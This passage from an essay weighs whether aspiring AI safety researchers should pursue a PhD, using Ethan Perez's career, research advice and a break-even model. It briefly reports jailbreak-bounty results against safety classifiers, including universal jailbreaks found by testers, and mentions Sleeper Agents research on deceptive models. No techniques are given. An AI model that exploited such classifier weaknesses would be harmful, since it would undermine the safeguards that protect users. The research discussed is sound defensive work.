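| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The lower cost is the strongest result. Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper, but their rebuilt version of the older design had a rate of only 0.073%, which means much of the improvement came before the new methods.

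The evidence for better security is weaker. Testers spent about 1,700 hours on the final system and found one serious breach in roughly 198,000 attempts. At the older design's rate they would have found about four, and a difference that small could be luck. Nobody found a universal jailbreak that got detailed answers to all eight questions. But expert testers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the third system in the table, with considerable effort and automated tools.

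### What Perez did on these projects

Both classifier papers include contribution statements, which are more informative than the author order. On the 2025 project, Perez helped decide what the team should work on, with Mrinank Sharma, Meg Tong, Jesse Mu and Jared Kaplan. He supervised the first stages with support from Sam Bowman. Sharma then took over, with support from Perez, Kaplan and Jan Leike. Perez also helped build the automated red-teaming software and decide how to present the paper. Others led the classifier training and ran the bounty programme.

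By the 2026 paper, two of his colleagues had moved into more senior roles. Sharma, the first author in 2025, was now last author and wrote most of the text. Jerry Wei, who had helped lead the classifier training, was joint first author and supervised the project with Sharma and Perez. Perez, listed second to last, had a smaller part than before, which is reasonable for a research lead whose colleagues have learned to run the project.

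Credit for *Sleeper Agents* is harder to divide. Perez is one of several people marked as primary contributors, and he helped write the proposal behind the paper. But Hubinger is first author and had worked on the theory of deceptive models before he joined Anthropic.

These projects also needed far more people than Perez's university research. The 2026 classifier paper has 29 authors, 14 of whom worked on the infrastructure for the probes and classifiers.

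## Using the example to decide about a PhD

80,000 Hours cites Perez's decision to pursue research experience and a doctorate instead of a robotics startup. MATS cites how he works rather than his decision to do a PhD. Its report *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (yams, Jones et al., 2024) draws on interviews with 31 key figures in the field and describes three types of researcher. Connectors link theory to experiments and choose what to test from their own ideas about AI risk. Amplifiers can do research but are best at managing people and projects. Iterators make progress through many fast experiments, and the report calls Perez the "central contemporary example" of this type.

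The MATS description would fit Perez just as well if he had never gone to NYU. To spot a good iterator, yams and colleagues compare how many papers or code contributions people of similar experience have produced, or how quickly they finish a programming test. They think someone with proven technical ability can become a useful iterator fairly quickly if they have a problem to work on and a community. So the description is a reason to practise running experiments, which people can do in a PhD or in a job.

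### Perez's advice on research

Perez doesn't appear to have said publicly whether other people should do a PhD. His advice is about research itself, and one of his 2024 pieces is on the reading list for *Week 8*, a session on research and careers from MAIA, MIT's AI alignment student group.

In *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* (2024), Perez lists what his strongest collaborators do well and roughly weights each skill: 70% for getting ideas to work quickly, 20% for steering the project, and 5% each for clear communication and everything else. A collaborator who is doing really well hears an idea one day and reports the next day whether it worked. Perez thinks most people can get good at these things in 6 to 18 months of deliberate practice, and says he was bad at implementing ideas quickly about six months into his own research.

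A PhD takes much longer than those 6 to 18 months. 80,000 Hours sees practice in setting a research agenda as the main benefit of a PhD, and only the 20% for steering resembles that. Perez gives steering even less weight for beginners because he often chooses the direction for them.

He starts with the test that takes the least effort. He sends a model 10 to 100 messages, then adds examples to the prompt, then generates many answers and keeps the best. He trains a model only if these fail, and uses reinforcement learning as a last resort. An experiment should take at most about 16 hours, so that it can run overnight and he can plan the next one in the morning.

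In *How I Select Alignment Research Projects*, an interview from April 2024, Perez describes two ways of choosing what to work on. He can start from a problem and look for a solution, or start from a promising result and work out what it might be useful for as he goes. He is wary of any project that needs a month of preparation before its first experiment. Before committing to a project, he writes a two-page proposal and sends it to people whose judgment he trusts. The most useful objection at that stage is that the project wouldn't matter much even if it succeeded.

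The red-teaming paper shows how much Perez gained from the people around him. During his DeepMind internship, he was searching large collections of Google queries, without much enthusiasm, for hard questions on which to test debate. A colleague asked whether he had tried generating the questions with a language model, and sent him some right after the meeting. Perez changed the project that week, and it later became automated red teaming. He says his own intuitions about alignment aren't particularly strong, and that working among people with good ones has helped him a lot. He also warns junior researchers that starting from whatever looks promising will probably work less well without a mentor.

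### Ideas and execution

One reader of the interview objected that Perez's method "sounds like a recipe for very mediocre projects". The reader argued that a researcher who follows what looks easy and what others are discussing will publish a lot, but that someone else would probably have done similar work anyway.

Perez replied that some existing research agendas are promising but short of people, so quick, competent work could double the amount of good research on one of them. He added that anyone who thinks the existing agendas are poor should ignore his advice. He also pointed out that *Sleeper Agents* began with a problem rather than an easy experiment. Hubinger had spent a week thinking about which model organisms would be worth building, and that thinking partly led to the project.

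Nobody can observe the papers that others would have written, so it is hard to tell whether safety research mainly lacks good ideas or people who can carry them out. The answer still matters for the PhD decision. If it mainly lacks people who can carry out good ideas, a beginner should learn to do that as fast as possible, probably on a strong engineering team. If it mainly lacks good ideas, years of practice in judging them are worth more. Someone who admires Perez mostly for his speed may therefore have a better reason to apply for engineering jobs than for a PhD.

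### The case for a PhD

*More People Getting into AI Safety Should Do a PhD* (Gleave, Ortega and McGowan, 2024) is the fullest case for a PhD, and mainly reflects the views of Adam Gleave, a co-founder of FAR.AI. Gleave and his coauthors recommend a PhD as the default for future research leads, and an engineering job for people who want to be research contributors.

They argue that a good mentor gives a PhD student faster feedback on research ideas. Testing an idea can take six months, so someone working alone finds out only about twice a year whether an idea was good. An experienced mentor can often tell at once how promising an idea is, so a student who proposes one every week gets feedback every week. Over time, the student learns to predict what the adviser and other good researchers would think, and eventually to disagree with them for good reasons. A PhD also offers three to five years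 of funding and considerable freedom, enough to attempt two or more ambitious projects. Contributors at companies get less practice of this kind because managers often set the agenda.

Gleave and colleagues admit that a PhD does little to teach students how to judge whether a result matters for safety. Students have to learn this through workshops, internships or colleagues who care about safety.

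Readers disagreed about how much of this happens in practice. One, who had a PhD in cognitive psychology and neuroscience, guessed that students usually spend less than 1% of their time learning to develop and evaluate research programmes. Another objected that many PhDs teach bad methods and unclear writing. Gleave agreed that some laboratories teach these things and that applicants should avoid them, but said that even an ordinary PhD teaches habits that self-taught researchers often lack, such as comparing a method with a simple baseline and repeating an experiment to see how much the result varies.

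### The case against a PhD

*Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* was written by someone who started a PhD in AI safety in Germany and left it. In the author's experience, feedback was the weak point. Projects last months or years, the student may see the supervisor once a week, and the supervisor may not be an expert on the topic. Companies and nonprofits usually offer a team to learn from and more frequent contact with a manager.

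Academics also have little computing power and often can't see inside the most advanced models. The author regularly dropped ideas for lack of computing power, but calls this a medium-sized problem. Academics can still test ideas on small models, build evaluations and do red teaming. It is harder for them to find out which problems are urgent at AI companies, or to get those companies to adopt a solution.

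Gleave and the former student disagree about feedback largely because Gleave has in mind a supervisor who is a good researcher with time for students, while the former student describes what happens without one. Both recommend talking to a supervisor's current students before accepting a place, and both think an excellent job can be better than a mediocre PhD. The former student also agrees that a PhD can build research taste. It is therefore more useful for an applicant to compare a particular PhD with the particular jobs on offer than to ask whether PhDs are worth doing in general.

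### How far the case carries over

The usual complaints about PhDs hardly applied to Perez. He had an adviser in industry, early access to GPT-3, money to hire collaborators and several industrial internships. His case is good evidence for doing a PhD with those advantages, but a student who would have one busy supervisor and a few processors can infer little from it.

He was also choosing between a PhD and a robotics startup. Many people who read his story today are choosing between a PhD and a safety fellowship or an engineering job at an AI company, either of which can teach research skills directly. Even if he was right to turn down the startup, that doesn't show that a PhD is better than these options.

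Perez's timing was also good. 80,000 Hours estimated that in 2022, when he graduated, only about 300 people were doing technical work on existential risks from AI. Perez recalls that around the time of GPT-3, few alignment researchers worked on language models and there were many easy discoveries to make. A thesis on finding faults in language models must have been a rare qualification when he graduated, and it is much less rare now.

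Selection bias is a bigger problem. Career advisers have good reason to publish stories that ended well, so readers don't hear about the students who made the same choice and left research. Similarly, knowing that most research leads have PhDs isn't enough to show that the degree helps. If 80% of leads have a PhD, but so did 80% of the people who tried to become leads, the degree made no difference to their chances. An applicant needs to know what share of the people who tried each route succeeded, and nobody seems to have measured this.

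The other researchers in the MATS report show that the degree isn't essential. It names eight people as iterators or connectors, and four of them have PhDs:

| | PhD | No PhD |
|---|---|---|
| Iterators | Ethan Perez, Dan Hendrycks | Neel Nanda, Chris Olah |
| Connectors | Paul Christiano, Alex Turner | Evan Hubinger, Buck Shlegeris |

Nanda and Olah became known for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and have led teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Hubinger, who doesn't have a PhD, led *Sleeper Agents* with Perez, who does. But eight well-known people aren't a fair sample, and several entered the field when it was tiny. Their careers show that someone can become a research lead without a PhD, but not how often people who try this succeed.

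### A break-even calculation

The value of a PhD also depends on how many years a researcher will have to use it. The numbers here are only an illustration. Suppose that someone without a PhD produces one unit of useful safety research a year for *T* years. Someone who does a PhD produces *f* units a year for five years, then *m* units a year for the remaining *T* − 5. Their totals are *T* and 5*f* + *m*(*T* − 5), which are equal when

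*m* = (*T* − 5*f*) / (*T* − 5)

The table gives this break-even value of *m* for a student who is half as productive as the person without a PhD (*f* = 0.5) and for one who is 80% as productive (*f* = 0.8).

| Useful years (*T*) | *m* needed if *f* = 0.5 | *m* needed if *f* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| 8 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 1.2 | 1.1 |

With ten useful years, a student who is half as productive during the PhD has to be 1.5 times as productive as the other person afterward to catch up. With six, the student has to be 3.5 times as productive, because only one year is left to make up for five at half productivity. With five or fewer, the student can't catch up at all. Doing useful safety research during the PhD helps a great deal, and a student who is fully productive (*f* = 1) loses nothing.

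One reader of Gleave's post thought a PhD could plausibly triple the quality of someone's research. At *f* = 0.5, even a tripling would make a PhD worthwhile only if *T* was more than 6.25 years.

Nobody knows *T*, but in this model that uncertainty favors the PhD, even though transformative AI might arrive next year. Another reader pointed out that people often confuse "within ten years", which includes next year, with "in ten years". Suppose that *f* = 0.5 and *m* = 1.5, so the PhD breaks even at ten years, and that *T* is equally likely to be 2 or 18. The PhD loses one unit if *T* is 2 and gains four if it is 18, so it comes out ahead on average. It can never lose more than 2.5 units, while the possible gain keeps growing with *T*. The conclusion reverses for someone who thinks research is more than four times as valuable if *T* is 2 as it is if *T* is 18.

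80,000 Hours likewise argues that uncertainty makes the delay less of a drawback, and that a student can drop out if time turns out to be short. In *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines*, 80,000 Hours adviser Alex Lawsen recommends thinking mostly about how well a particular PhD suits the person.

The model omits pay, health, the risk of dropping out, and the jobs that require a degree. It also treats research as a single quantity, although one important idea can be worth more than years of competent experiments. Its weakest assumption is probably that useful work stops suddenly after *T* years. AI could instead take over parts of research gradually and make the remaining human decisions more valuable for a while.

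### Forecasts and hiring needs

Forecasts of when AI could take over research differ too widely to settle the question. 80,000 Hours thinks it plausible that AI will transform society by the end of the 2030s, but is highly uncertain about the date. Someone who applies in December 2026 would start in autumn 2027 and finish around 2032. At *f* = 0.5, the break-even value of *m* would be 1.4 if people could still do useful research until late 2039 (a *T* of about 12), but 3.5 if they could do so only until late 2033.

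John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 for MATS. Organisations still wanted iterators, but expected to need fewer junior people for technical work within two to five years. They expected research taste, strategic judgment and the ability to direct AI systems to become more important. Most of the technical organisations thought connectors would become more valuable within two years.

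This favors the skills a good PhD teaches, and makes Perez's fast experimental style a less reliable model for beginners than it was in 2024. But employers' predictions can be wrong. Even in 2024, a member of Anthropic's interpretability team replied to yams and colleagues that their report undervalued research engineers, and that managers were the team's most important hire.

The degree itself may not help much with hiring. The organisations that MATS interviewed had too few senior people to supervise juniors, so they relied heavily on references from researchers they already trusted. They gave little weight to ordinary academic references, since "every professor says their students are brilliant". A PhD student who never works with anyone in safety could graduate with good papers but without the kind of reference these organisations rely on.

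### Choosing a PhD and knowing when to leave

An applicant can find out a good deal before accepting a place:

- **Adviser.** Current and former students know how often the adviser meets them, how useful the meetings are and how the adviser treats people. They can also say whether the laboratory cares about getting results right or only about publishing them.
- **Freedom.** Some professors hire students for a project that already has a grant, which removes much of the benefit of a PhD. It is worth asking the adviser about two or three specific ideas and seeing which they would allow.
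- **Safety relevance.** An applicant can write a one- or two-page proposal, then ask safety researchers whether success would matter and other AI researchers whether the idea is feasible. An adviser who doesn't work on safety can still be a good choice if people nearby do.
- **Access to models.** The applicant should ask which models students can use, who pays for the computing, and whether the adviser allows internships. Someone who wants to study the largest models needs better answers than someone who can work with small ones.

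Someone who is undecided about a PhD can still apply. In *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* (2024), Bilal Chughtai estimates that applications take a few days to a few weeks of work, with fees of around $80 each. Many deadlines fall in mid-December, and the applicant can wait until the following September to decide. Working as an engineer for a year or two first can also help, although a student used to an industry salary will feel the pay cut.

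Gleave and colleagues suggest that new PhD students first work closely with someone experienced, even on another person's project, and move to their own ideas after the first year or two. A student who still has no say over projects by the third year isn't getting the training that justified the PhD. Other bad signs are an adviser who rarely gives useful feedback, and research that nobody in safety would use.

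*Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* is by someone who planned from the start to reconsider later, and who left after becoming unhappy and unproductive and losing faith in the work. Chughtai warns that leaving may upset the adviser and make professors warier of students from the safety community. Perez's advice about stalled projects is also useful here. The ones that waste the most time make some progress but never produce a clear result, and Perez finds it easier to drop them when he has a specific alternative in mind. A student whose PhD has stalled in this way can look for a job or another laboratory before deciding, and leave if the offer is clearly better than another year of the PhD.
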